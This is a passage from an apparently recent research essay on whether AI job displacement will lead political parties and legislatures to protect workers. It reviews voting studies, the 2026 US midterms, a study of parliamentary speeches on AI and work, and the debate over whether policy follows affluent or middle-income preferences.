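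Anelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the left did poorly. Tight budgets made promises of compensation less believable, the main parties of left and right had converged on welfare policy, and weaker unions no longer tied factory workers to the left. The radical right made a vague but broad promise to protect workers and take back control from global forces. This may have appealed to people who would rather stop the change than be compensated for it, a preference many threatened workers expressed in the surveys on AI.

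#### Blaming immigrants and trade

Workers threatened by automation may also have blamed the wrong cause. In *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Gallego and Kurer (2022) explain that this could happen because technological change is complicated and hard to see, and people are quick to interpret events as conflicts between their own group and outsiders. Politicians can encourage this when they have more to gain from talking about immigration or trade.

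Experiments offer some support for this explanation. Di Tella and Rodrik found that people tend to prefer trade protection in response to job losses, even when technology caused the losses. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz asked people to propose layoffs at a company. Participants chose to lay off more immigrants when the company was bringing in labour-saving machines than when it was restructuring for unspecified reasons.

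But the people in the layoff experiment knew that machines had caused the cuts, so they can't simply have mistaken the cause. Automation itself seems to have made them less generous to outsiders. This would also explain why Americans' opposition to immigration did not soften when Zhang told them, in experiments, that automation was the bigger threat to jobs.

Many people who were out of work saw technology as part of the problem. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were not working. About 35% said one reason was that technology had replaced jobs, slightly more than the 32% who mentioned jobs going overseas.

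Hostility to immigrants probably doesn't fully explain the link between robots and support for the radical right. In their 2021 study, Anelli and colleagues still found the link after controlling for nativism, cultural traditionalism, globalisation and perceived threats to status. But surveys measure these attitudes imperfectly, so they could still explain some of the remaining effect.

#### Loss of status

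Gidron and Hall argue that economic and cultural changes together make people anxious about their standing in society, which leads some of them, especially working-class men, to support the populist right. A factory worker who loses a job might receive generous benefits and still feel that society no longer values people like them.

Other research also separates status from hardship. *Who is left behind* measures people's income relative to others' and attributes populist radical-right voting to a loss of position rather than to worsening finances. According to Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties*, far-right support depends on the risk of unemployment, not on hardship itself, and a partner's risk can matter even when someone's own job is fairly safe. These findings agree with Kurer's, but people who fear for their jobs may also be worried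 about future income, and that worry is hard to separate from concern about status.

Status is one of several things people get from work besides pay. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. Among those whose priorities Jacobs could classify, about 33% valued work mainly for its own sake, 26% for pay and benefits, 23% for the company of others, and 17% for recognition. These shares were similar across income groups and between white-collar and blue-collar workers.

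Jacobs uses a simple model to ask how much money would make up for giving up a job. Let M be a person's pay, and let N₁ and N₀ be the value of everything else in their life with the job and without it. If α is the value of an extra dollar, the income they need is

T = M + (N₁ − N₀)/α.

Full wage replacement (T = M) is enough for someone who gets only pay from work, but it would leave someone who also loses friends or a sense of purpose worse off.

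The survey measured T by offering people a guaranteed income if they left their job, starting at 60% of their salary and rising to 120%. A slight majority would leave for 80% or less, and about three-quarters for 100%. One in five refused even 120%. That share was 23% among people who valued work for its own sake and 14% among those who worked mainly for pay.

Jacobs concludes that income support may be necessary but not sufficient. The answers support this for a minority of the sample. Most of the sample, including many people who said they cared about more than money, would leave their jobs for less than full pay, which under the model means they value life without the job more than life with it. Losing a job to a machine is also very different from leaving voluntarily, and could hurt someone's pride even if the payment were the same.

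The political results support the status explanation even less. Jacobs expected people who valued work for more than its pay to react more strongly to AI. At first the opposite seemed true, since people who worked mainly for pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. But believing that AI would take one's own job was not significantly associated with intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party in any of the four groups.

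Jacobs found the expected pattern when using people's predictions about jobs in their industry instead. Those who expected AI to harm these jobs were more pessimistic about its political effects, and the relationship was stronger among people who valued work for more than pay. But someone who is generally gloomy about AI will tend to answer both questions negatively. The survey was also conducted only once, so it can't show whether the fear or the political attitude came first.

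#### Withdrawal from politics

Some threatened workers may have stopped voting instead of changing parties. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to automation were less satisfied with government and democracy and felt less able to influence politics. Their data on individual votes include only people who said which party they had supported, so the data can't show how many didn't vote.

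A party's vote share can rise without any new supporters if other parties' supporters stop voting, but the drop in turnout would have to be very large to explain the European results. For the radical right's share to rise from 5.7% to 7.5% through lower turnout alone, about 24% of all voters would have to stop voting (5.7 ÷ 7.5 = 0.76), and none of them could be radical-right supporters.

In the US, where two parties have nearly equal support, a much smaller change would be enough. A candidate with 48% of the two-party vote would rise to 49% if 2% of voters, all from the other side, stayed home. That one-point gain is about the size of Frey and colleagues' estimate for one standard deviation more exposure. Their county results could therefore reflect discouraged Democrats as well as people who switched to Trump.

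### Whether AI repeats the pattern

Padilla's *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* looks for the same pattern among workers exposed to AI in 26 European countries. It measures exposure by comparing the capabilities described in patents with each occupation's tasks. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to support radical-right parties, which Padilla attributes to workers wrongly blaming migration and losing political trust. The results suggest that these parties could gain support beyond their traditional working-class base.

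The survey data come from waves 8 to 10 of the European Social Survey, roughly 2016 to 2022, so the results can hardly reflect reactions to ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. People in occupations that AI could affect may have had other reasons to favour the radical right. Jacobs surveyed people much more recently, asked them directly about AI, and found no such association with voting. However, Jacobs grouped right-wing and populist parties together, and in 2026 the main right-wing parties in the US and India were in government, so a vote for them was not necessarily a protest.

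Education is a reason to expect voters to respond differently to AI. In Jacobs's data, graduates had about 40% lower odds of intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party than similar people without a degree. In the European robot study, production workers were about 4.6 percentage points more likely than clerks to vote for the radical right, after controlling for automation exposure and values. A software developer who loses status may therefore be less likely than a car worker to move toward these parties.

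Many educated workers have also gained from technology. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll found that as British workplaces adopted computers, educated workers in industries that used them heavily became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. Gallego and Kurer argue that the winners from technological change outnumber the losers and tend to support the political status quo. AI could turn some of those winners into losers, but they would not necessarily vote as factory workers did. In Jacobs's British sample, people who valued the company of colleagues favoured redistribution more if they expected AI to take their job.

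In other ways, robots are a closer precedent for AI than they seem. Gallego and Kurer describe German research in which existing workers mostly kept their jobs when firms adopted robots, but firms hired fewer young people, who then chose other occupations. The evidence on AI so far is similar. Young people who miss out may experience what Kurer and van Staalduinen call status discordance, a gap between the position someone expected as a child and the one they reach as an adult, such as when a graduate ends up working in a shop.

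### The 2026 midterms

In an NBC exit poll at the American midterms of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, a crucial or major factor. Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres, 40 of them against the industry. But Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

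The poll and Transformer's judgement are compatible, because a lifelong Democrat who dislikes AI can truthfully call it a major factor and still vote as before. An issue decides a vote only if it changes someone's choice of candidate or leads them to turn out. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but the party that doesn't hold the presidency usually gains in midterms anyway.

The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, though people can oppose each for different reasons. Someone may vote against a data centre because they blame it for their power bill, without feeling that AI threatens their job. Blocking the building also does not protect a software developer nearby, whose employer can use AI that runs in another state. The 40 defeats are therefore strong evidence of anger about data centres, at least where opponents had managed to force a vote, but weak evidence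 that people voted to protect workers.

The local measures show that voters will act against the AI industry when they can vote on a single question. In a congressional race, they also weigh abortion, prices, immigration and party loyalty. A local or state measure on layoffs or advance notice would be a fairer test of whether they would vote for job protection.

Candidates of both parties talked about job losses during the campaign, as well as power bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But if both candidates in a race say they are worried about jobs, a worker who fears being replaced has little reason to switch from one to the other.

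## What parties offer workers

That worker would have a reason to switch if one party offered more than the other. The hopeful argument's third premise is that parties will offer more because they want the votes of the many people who are worried. But research on how parties choose which issues to take up gives several reasons why they might neglect a popular cause.

### Why parties avoid some popular causes

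Political scientists say that a party owns an issue when voters think it handles that issue better than its rivals do. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, Petrocik (1996) found that candidates in US presidential elections from 1960 to 1992 stressed different problems in their campaigns. Election results followed voters' concerns, so each side had a reason to draw attention to the issues it owned. Candidates still stressed different issues in the 2026 House races, where Democrats' advertisements focused more on the cost of living and Republicans' on crime and taxes (Wesleyan Media Project, *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, 2026).

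Issue ownership also affects what parties do in office. In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan (2013) finds that American parties prioritize the issues they own when they make laws and spend money, but that they don't perform better on those issues or offer more popular policies. If one party came to own the issue of AI and jobs, threatened workers could expect more laws on the subject, but the laws wouldn't necessarily be good.

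It is not yet clear which party voters would trust most to handle AI job loss. Voters usually trust the left more on unemployment and welfare, while right-wing parties have closer ties to business and stronger reputations on growth. AI affects both jobs and growth, so a left-wing party that brings up job losses may soon have to argue about competitiveness, where its opponents are stronger.

Parties also play down issues that divide their own voters. Van de Wardt (2014), in *Putting the damper on*, found this in a study of 197 parties in 14 western European countries between 1986 and 2006. Small, specialised parties did it as much as large ones.

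Even a popular promise can lose a party votes. Suppose a party has 40% of the vote and promises strict limits on AI, which two-thirds of all voters like, including two-thirds of its own. The promise wins over 5% of the other parties' voters, a gain of 3 points (60 × 0.05). But if 30% of the party's own voters who dislike the promise leave, it loses 4 points (40 × ⅓ × 0.30). AI could easily divide a party this way, because people who feel threatened by it and people who find it useful want different kinds of protection.

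Some parties are better placed than others to risk campaigning on AI job loss. In *Issue entrepreneurship*, Hobolt (2015) defines the term as taking up a neglected subject and adopting a position far from the mainstream. Opposition parties have the most to gain from a subject that splits their rivals. But *Exploiting the cracks* adds that in countries with many parties, those that regularly join coalitions hold back from raising such subjects, because they may need those rivals as partners later. This reasoning suggests that parties on the radical left and radical right, which rarely govern, are the most likely to campaign on AI job loss.

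### Speeches on AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg's study of parliamentary speeches is the broadest test of what parties have offered so far. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026, mostly in lower houses, and left out procedural remarks. They then searched these for words related to AI, automation and algorithms in each language, which gave them 19,411 speeches. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified 5,317 of those as connecting the technology with work.

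The model labelled each speech by diagnosis (AI as a threat to workers or an opportunity) and by response (enablement, restriction, training or compensation), with up to two labels of each kind. The researchers withheld the speaker's party from the model so that assumptions about parties, such as that socialists want regulation, would not affect the labels, although the party is probably clear from many speeches.

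To check the results, a human coder labelled 538 speeches. The model agreed with this coder 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. For labelling responses, it scored 0.878 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed labels. A second person coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen because they were difficult. On these, agreement on relevance fell to 85.8% and the score for responses fell to 0.828. The labels are accurate enough to compare common responses across party families, but mistakes matter more for rare ones.

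Politicians still seldom discuss AI and work. Speeches on the subject rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026. Enablement accounted for 55.2% of the mentions of proposed responses, restriction for 21.8%, training for 20.6% and compensation for 2.3%.

Even these figures overstate the attention to displaced workers. Chueri and Törnberg also grouped the speeches within each category by topic, though they validated this exploratory step less carefully than the main labels. The largest topic in the restriction category, at 36.1%, was copyright and the protection of media and creative work, which may help musicians and journalists but not software developers. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2% of the category, or about 6% of all responses (0.272 × 0.218). Less than half of the training category was about retraining employees, and the rest concerned schools,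 AI specialists and research.

Party families differed much more in what they said about AI than in how often they mentioned it. The percentages below are the researchers' estimates for speeches with a clear diagnosis. One speech can describe both a threat and an opportunity.

| Party family | What AI means for work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in fewer than a third | Restriction |
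| Greens | More often a threat | Restriction and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement |
| Radical right | Much the same, with slightly more mention of threat | Enablement |

All seven party families mentioned training at broadly similar rates. Training suits parties that want faster adoption as well as those that want to help workers cope, so any party can propose it without upsetting its supporters.

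Social democrats matter most for the third premise because they are the traditional party family of organised labour. Their position falls in the middle because they usually call for restriction when they describe AI as a threat, but overwhelmingly call for enablement when they describe it as an opportunity. This may reflect their voters, who include secure, well-educated employees as well as people whose jobs are at risk.

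Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour enabling it, while opposition parties were more likely to call it a threat and to favour restricting it. Support for training differed little between the two. The comparison accounts for party family, country and year, but it doesn't show that taking office changes a party's position, since parties that often govern may be more cautious to begin with. The pattern is still discouraging for threatened workers, because the parties most willing to restrict AI tend to be out of power. A change of government could still matter, though, because party families differed from each other much more than governing parties differed from opposition parties.

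### Why the radical right has not taken up the cause

The theory of issue entrepreneurship roughly predicts how the radical left behaves, but not how the radical right does. Radical-right parties have gained votes where robots spread, yet they talk about AI and work much as mainstream conservatives do. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI fits these parties' existing language about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries, and that workplace regulation fits it less well.

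Populists may also find AI job loss harder to campaign on because there is no obvious foreign culprit. In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue that populists attack offshoring more than automation because offshoring benefits an identifiable group of outsiders. When software takes over a developer's work, no foreign worker gains the job. European nationalists could still blame American AI companies, but they would then probably demand national AI rather than less AI.

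Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, tested how voters in ten countries respond to candidates who promise to protect workers. They showed people excerpts from speeches that promised protection from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in consumer demand. Some versions added populist language, some added both populist and ethno-nationalist language, and some added neither. People were less supportive of protecting workers when the threat was technology than when it was something else, but workers who felt vulnerable to technology liked all the versions.

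A nationalist party could probably win some votes by promising protection from AI, but fewer than it could win by attacking offshoring. It may also have many of these voters already. If threatened factory workers support a party for its stance on immigration, the party gains little by also offering them rules on automation. Many of the workers AI now threatens are graduates, who are less likely to vote for the radical right. Chueri and Törnberg think visible job losses could still change these parties' position.

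### Why compensation is so rare

The researchers found only 125 mentions of compensation, about one for every 12,000 speeches in the collection. About 80 were about income support and the rest were about shorter working hours. With so few cases, a modest number of coding errors could noticeably change compensation's share of responses, but even if the true number were twice as high, that share would still be under 5%.

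Chueri and Törnberg suggest that people who lose work to AI may not yet form a stable group large enough for parties to organise around. This fits the labour-market evidence, since people who were never hired are hard to organise. If they are right, parties will probably talk more about compensation once job losses are larger and easier to see.

Parties may be neglecting people who already want help. Roughly half of the people who felt threatened in the OECD's survey supported compensation, but it makes up only a tiny share of parliamentary responses. This might not change even if more workers lose their jobs, because people who become unemployed are more likely to stop voting, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*, which cites Kurer. Parties would then gain few votes by offering compensation to the people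 who most need it.

Displacement and loss of income did make up 53.1% of what speakers said about threats, but those who described a threat usually asked for restriction. That is a reasonable response to losses that mostly haven't happened yet, and threatened workers also tend to prefer it. For compensation, then, the first explanation seems more plausible for now. The case for neglect is stronger for restriction, which most party families mention much less than enablement. Chueri and Törnberg don't claim to have shown a gap between what workers want and what parties say, because the surveys and speeches cover different countries and years.

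The search method may also make compensation look rarer than it is. The 5,317 speeches exclude any that call for higher unemployment benefits without mentioning AI or automation, but those benefits would help a developer displaced by AI just as much. In a country with a generous welfare state, politicians may see no need for a separate AI scheme.

Speeches are an imperfect guide to what parties will enact. A politician can easily propose a policy in a speech, but a law has to get past coalition partners, courts, officials and organised interests. Governments can also do things they rarely discuss in plenary debates. The speeches are better evidence of which ideas parties want to be associated with. They end in April 2026, before the American midterm campaign made AI more prominent.

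### The Democrats and Sanders

American speakers were among the most optimistic in the study, along with those of Canada, Taiwan and Germany. An important exception is Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate committee for health, education, labour and pensions published a report warning that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. That is equal to about 59% of the people now in work.

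The estimate has a weak basis. For *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a government database and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how far machines could automate each task within ten years. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks double weight. They then converted the score into a percentage of employees displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023.

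A language model has no special knowledge of what machines will be able to do in ten years, and some of its answers look odd. It put losses at 65% for teaching assistants but 54% for software developers, even though AI was already much better at developers' work. The larger problem is that the method counts exposure to AI as job loss. If AI takes over half of a developer's tasks, each developer can produce twice as much. Firms will then need as many developers as before if cheaper software leads customers to order twice as much, but only half as many if customers order no more. We can't predict from task ratings which will happen. The staff acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result one potential future, but readers will remember the headline number more easily than that caveat.

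The report's proposals don't depend on the number being right. They include a tax on robots at large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI; a 32-hour week with no loss of pay; at least 45% of board seats for directors elected by workers; and a requirement that large companies give workers at least 20% of their stock. Others, such as paid family leave, traditional pensions and a ban on share buybacks, have little to do with AI specifically. Sanders has fitted AI job loss into an existing programme, much as Chueri and Törnberg found parties doing elsewhere.

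A shorter working week is one of the few ideas here that could help graduates who were never hired. If the week falls from 40 hours to 32 and hourly productivity stays the same, employers need 25% more people to do the same work. But keeping weekly pay the same raises the hourly cost of labour by 25%, which gives employers a stronger reason to use AI instead.

### The split among Republicans

President Trump argues that communities should welcome data centres for their jobs, investment and strategic value, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and usually a Trump ally, takes a different position in an essay quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026). He writes that whether AI improves working people's lives "depends on the choices we make now", and that the country can't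 leave those choices to venture capitalists and engineers.

Hawley's campaign has exposed a division among Republicans, according to a Politico story summarised in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Kuttner (2026), in *The Post-Trump Republican to Watch (and Watch Out For)*, sees Hawley as offering the party a very different future from the one its other presidential contenders offer. Hawley is not completely alone. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, describes Bannon, Trump's former strategist, as an unlikely partner of Sanders in the backlash against AI, and the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, has called for restrictions on data centres.

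According to van de Wardt's evidence, this kind of split leads a party to play down an issue. The split also makes it harder to say that the radical right favours AI. In a two-party system, nationalists who want to restrict AI have to argue with their own party's leaders instead of founding a rival party.

### What the 2026 campaign advertisements promised

The Democrats had a clear opportunity to make AI their issue, but they were slow to use it. In September, Winsor (2026) argued in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that neither party had claimed the issue and that Democratic leaders seemed reluctant to do so, though data centres were a partial exception.

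Until then the parties had been fairly evenly matched even on data centres. From January to August, advertisements that mentioned data centres and supported Republican candidates cost over $22 million, and those supporting Democrats cost over $21 million, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Both sides complained about tax breaks and electricity bills. For the general election, however, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports $140 million in spending from Democrats and $28 million from Republicans, using figures from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. Most of the Democratic money must have come in September and October. AdImpact found no advertisement that made an openly positive case for data centres, so Trump's argument about jobs was largely missing from the advertising.

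The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) lists 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns for Congress or governor that ran at least one advertisement on what the group calls tech accountability. The group advocates tougher rules for technology companies, so it has an interest in showing that its cause wins votes. Its search of digital advertisements also gave priority to candidates and to organisations such as the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly supports Democrats. But AdImpact's spending figures, which don't come from an advocacy group, show a similar imbalance between the parties.

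The more important problem for displaced workers is that the group's search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not jobs, layoffs or automation. The most common themes it found were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. The count therefore shows that Democrats attacked technology companies, but not that they offered anything to people who lose work. It could also have missed candidates who promised such help without using any of the search terms.

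Individual campaigns had a similar emphasis. In Pennsylvania, the Democrat Paige Cognetti used the slogan "we're not for sale" in a television advertisement against data centres (Levy 2026, *‘We’re not for sale’*). Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, ran a $4 million campaign attacking Cognetti's opponent, Rob Bresnahan, and three other House Republicans for voting to block state AI laws. The group's polls found that voters in the four districts trusted Democrats more to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points (Curi 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). Earlier national polls had found Americans unsure which party to trust on AI. Democrats may be starting to gain an advantage on the issue, but Tomorrow Together paid for the district polls shortly before running its advertisements, and the result concerns holding executives accountable rather than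 protecting jobs.

Some of the anger about data centres may come from fear of losing work. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* links the anger to wider fears, including that AI will take jobs, and notes that candidates combined data centres, electricity rates and affordability into one message. A candidate can appeal to workers worried about AI with an advertisement about power bills, without saying what should happen to them if they are laid off.

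Voters may not have pressed for an answer. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exit poll's much higher figure included everyone who called AI and data centres a major factor. Buchanan's respondents also said Democrats should crack down on AI companies and data centres, as well as health insurers and drug companies. Democrats could satisfy that demand with rules on electricity prices or children's safety, without helping people who have lost their jobs.

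## Whose preferences become law

Even if parties promised displaced workers more, legislatures would still have to pass the laws. The fourth premise of the hopeful argument is that they will. This seems plausible because voters with ordinary incomes greatly outnumber the rich.

### Why the majority should win

Meltzer and Richard's theory of redistribution turns this arithmetic into a prediction: when incomes become more unequal, governments redistribute more. In a simplified version, the government takes a share t of everyone's income and divides the money equally. Taxes also waste some income, for example because people work less. Suppose the waste is t²/2 of the average income ȳ. Someone who earns y then ends up with

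(1 − t)y + tȳ − (t²/2)ȳ.

A person with a below-average income y is best off when the tax rate t is 1 − y/ȳ, where ȳ is the average income. People with above-average incomes want no tax. If the election is only about the tax rate, the median voter's preferred rate wins, because a majority prefers it to any other.

Suppose the median income is $60,000 and the average is $75,000. In the model, the median voter wants a tax of 20%. If AI raises profits that go mostly to the rich, and the average climbs to $90,000, the median voter wants 33%. But the model doesn't always predict more help for people who lose out. If AI instead cuts the pay of well-paid professionals, and the average falls to $70,000, the median voter wants only 14%.

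The prediction often fails. American incomes have become much more unequal since the 1970s, but support for redistribution has not grown to match. Real elections decide many questions at once, and people with low incomes vote less. The model also leaves out the risk of losing one's income, which the earlier insurance example covered.

The median voter may also side with the rich. According to *Who Gets Represented?*, the average welfare preferences of high and low earners differ by more than 30 points, and middle earners are much closer to the high earners. A government that followed the median voter exactly would then disappoint the poor.

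### Agreement and influence

Another possibility is that governments don't follow the median voter. This is hard to test, since policy can match what a group wants just because a more powerful group wants the same thing. Such a match is called agreement. It differs from responsiveness, which is the extent to which policy changes when a group's preferences change.

In this invented example, a government decides ten questions by looking only at what the affluent want.

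| Proposal | Middle-income majority | Affluent majority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | For | For | Becomes law |
| 6–8 | Against | Against | Fails |
| 9: wage insurance | For | Against | Fails |
| 10: tax relief for firms that buy AI | Against | For | Becomes law |

The middle gets its way on eight of the ten questions because the affluent agree with it, so the government can look responsive to the middle while following the affluent. Proposal 1 would still become law if the middle turned against it, but not if the affluent did. The first eight results would be the same if the government followed only the middle, so only the last two show who has influence. Those two may matter more to a displaced worker than the other eight.

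### Evidence from the United States

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence over federal policy in a 2014 study of 1,779 survey questions. The questions came from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002, and each asked whether people favoured a specific policy change. Gilens and his assistants checked whether each change happened within four years.

Surveys group incomes differently, so Gilens estimated how support varied with income in each one and calculated the likely support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 50th percentile represents average citizens and the 90th represents economic elites. For organised groups, he compared the number of powerful groups for and against each change. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, reprints the main results, which show how strongly each set of preferences predicts policy:

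| Preferences of | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Organised groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The apparent influence of average citizens almost vanishes once the analysis accounts for affluent people and interest groups. With the other groups held neutral, a policy change that one in five affluent people supported had about an 18% chance of being adopted, and one that four in five supported had a 45% chance. The chance stayed near 30% however many average citizens supported the change.

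The three together explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so most of what decides policy is missing from the model. Bashir finds that even policy changes with at least 80% support among the affluent happened only 52% of the time, against 47% for changes equally popular with people on median incomes. This bias towards the status quo is bad for workers who want new protection, because firms can adopt AI without a new law, but it may help preserve workers' existing unemployment insurance.

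#### Similar preferences

The main difficulty is that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things. Their levels of support for policies have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gilens and Page attributed 17% of the shared variation to survey error that affected both groups, which reduced the correlation to 0.78.

Bashir argued that this was still too high to separate the two groups reliably. He simulated a world in which average citizens had substantial influence, with a true coefficient of 0.41, and the method wrongly estimated the coefficient as near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5% of the simulated datasets, and that the average estimate in those was already only 0.11. Without this filtering, and without converting the simulated outcomes to yes or no, fewer than 1% of the estimates were near zero.

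Gilens's reply seems to answer the simulation, but it doesn't settle how much of the correlation is survey error. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research* (Enns, 2026), the results change considerably with the size of the correction for this error. Enns thinks Gilens and Page almost certainly made it too large.

#### Who wins when they disagree

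A more direct approach is to count wins. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on 89.6% of the same 1,779 questions. They disagreed on the other 185:

| | Change happened | Change did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, affluent against | 20 | 58 |
| Affluent in favour, middle against | 40 | 67 |

When affluent and middle-income people disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and middle-income people 87 times (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. This contradicts the popular idea that the rich almost always win, but it doesn't show that the two groups have equal influence.

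The middle opposed change more often than the affluent did, and most changes fail. If neither group had any influence and all 185 proposals had the same 32% chance of being adopted, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87. Instead, the affluent won about 98 times and the middle about 87. Changes that only the affluent wanted happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle wanted. Branham and colleagues report that this difference is just statistically significant (p = 0.05), though a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.09.

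They also coded most of these policies as liberal or conservative. The affluent won 15 conservative changes and 8 liberal ones that the middle opposed, while the middle won no conservative changes that the affluent opposed. The poor did somewhat worse than either group, mainly because the middle and the affluent blocked changes that the poor wanted. Common Dreams (2016) reports that 18.6% of proposals favoured only by low-income groups passed.

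How much this matters depends on which laws are affected. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, argued that people who get what they want only because the affluent agree are not really in control. He also found that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this finding came from 5.1% of the data, and that equal success for the middle would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. But a national wage insurance scheme would count as just one outcome, and it could matter a great deal to displaced workers.

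#### Why the poor may seem to have no influence

In earlier work, Gilens used only questions on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the poor and the affluent, this left 723 questions. The coefficient relating a group's support to whether a policy was adopted was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor.

Enns's 2026 paper shows how this method can hide real influence. Suppose that proposals the affluent like more than the poor do have a better chance of passing, for whatever reason. These invented pass rates show what could happen:

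| Support among the poor | Proposals the affluent like more | Proposals the poor like more | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | none | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | none | 30% | 30% |

Within each kind of proposal, those with more support among the poor are more likely to pass. But when the two kinds are combined, the chance of passing is 30% regardless of how much the poor support a proposal, an example of Simpson's paradox.

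When Enns allowed the two kinds of proposal to have different starting chances, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. When he simulated equal influence for both groups, Gilens's method wrongly gave results almost identical to the published ones.

This doesn't prove that the poor have influence. In another simulation, policy followed only the affluent, yet a corrected analysis still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31 because the two groups' preferences were so similar. Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't be used to determine which income group policymakers respond to. He also finds that the opinion of the public as a whole, which includes the affluent, predicts policy at least as well as the positions of business groups do.

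In the corrected results, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did still had about three times the odds of passing, at any given level of support among the poor (e^1.18 ≈ 3.3). The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…* (2026), suggests that this is close to what people already took Gilens to mean. Enns disagrees, because some of these proposals were unpopular with both groups. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, so a better chance of passing it would hardly be a victory for the affluent. Enns suggests that business groups, the very rich or politicians' own views could explain the higher odds.

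This debate largely leaves out the very rich. Enns notes that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The data also end before the Supreme Court loosened limits on campaign spending in 2010. In *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) find that legislators' votes have since become more responsive to the wealthy, particularly on fiscal bills.

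### Countries where campaign money matters less

If donations explain why affluent citizens have more influence, their advantage should be smaller in countries where parties depend less on private money. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer tested this in Germany by comparing public opinion on specific proposals with what parliament then did. They found that policy followed the preferences of better-off Germans more closely than those of the poor. Schakel also found a bias towards the affluent in the Netherlands, as did Mathisen in Norway.

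These results suggest that American campaign finance is at most part of the explanation. Other possible causes, found in all these countries, include lower turnout among the poor and parliaments full of graduates who rarely worry about losing a routine job.

But many of the European studies use methods that Enns criticises. Some restrict the data to questions on which groups differ, as Gilens did. Others measure the effect of the gap between the two groups' support. Let R be support among the rich and M support among the middle. If the model contains only the gap, then

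policy = a + c(R − M) = a + cR − cM,

so any positive effect of the rich automatically becomes an equal negative effect of the middle. Adding M separately gives

policy = a + bM + c(R − M) = a + (b − c)M + cR,

which is the ordinary comparison of the two groups written differently, with the same problem of similar preferences.

Research across several countries also conflicts. Enns cites work, including a study by Elkjær and Iversen, in which policy sometimes matches the preferences of middle-income or even low-income people more closely than those of the rich. The European evidence gives reason to doubt that limiting campaign money would be enough to give workers equal influence, but it doesn't establish how unequal their influence is now.

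### When AI threatens well-paid workers

Earlier automation mostly threatened factory workers and clerks, who had modest incomes and little political influence. AI can also do much of the work of software developers, lawyers and financial analysts. Many of them have household incomes near or above the 90th percentile, the level Gilens uses to represent the "affluent".

#### The case that everyone gains protection

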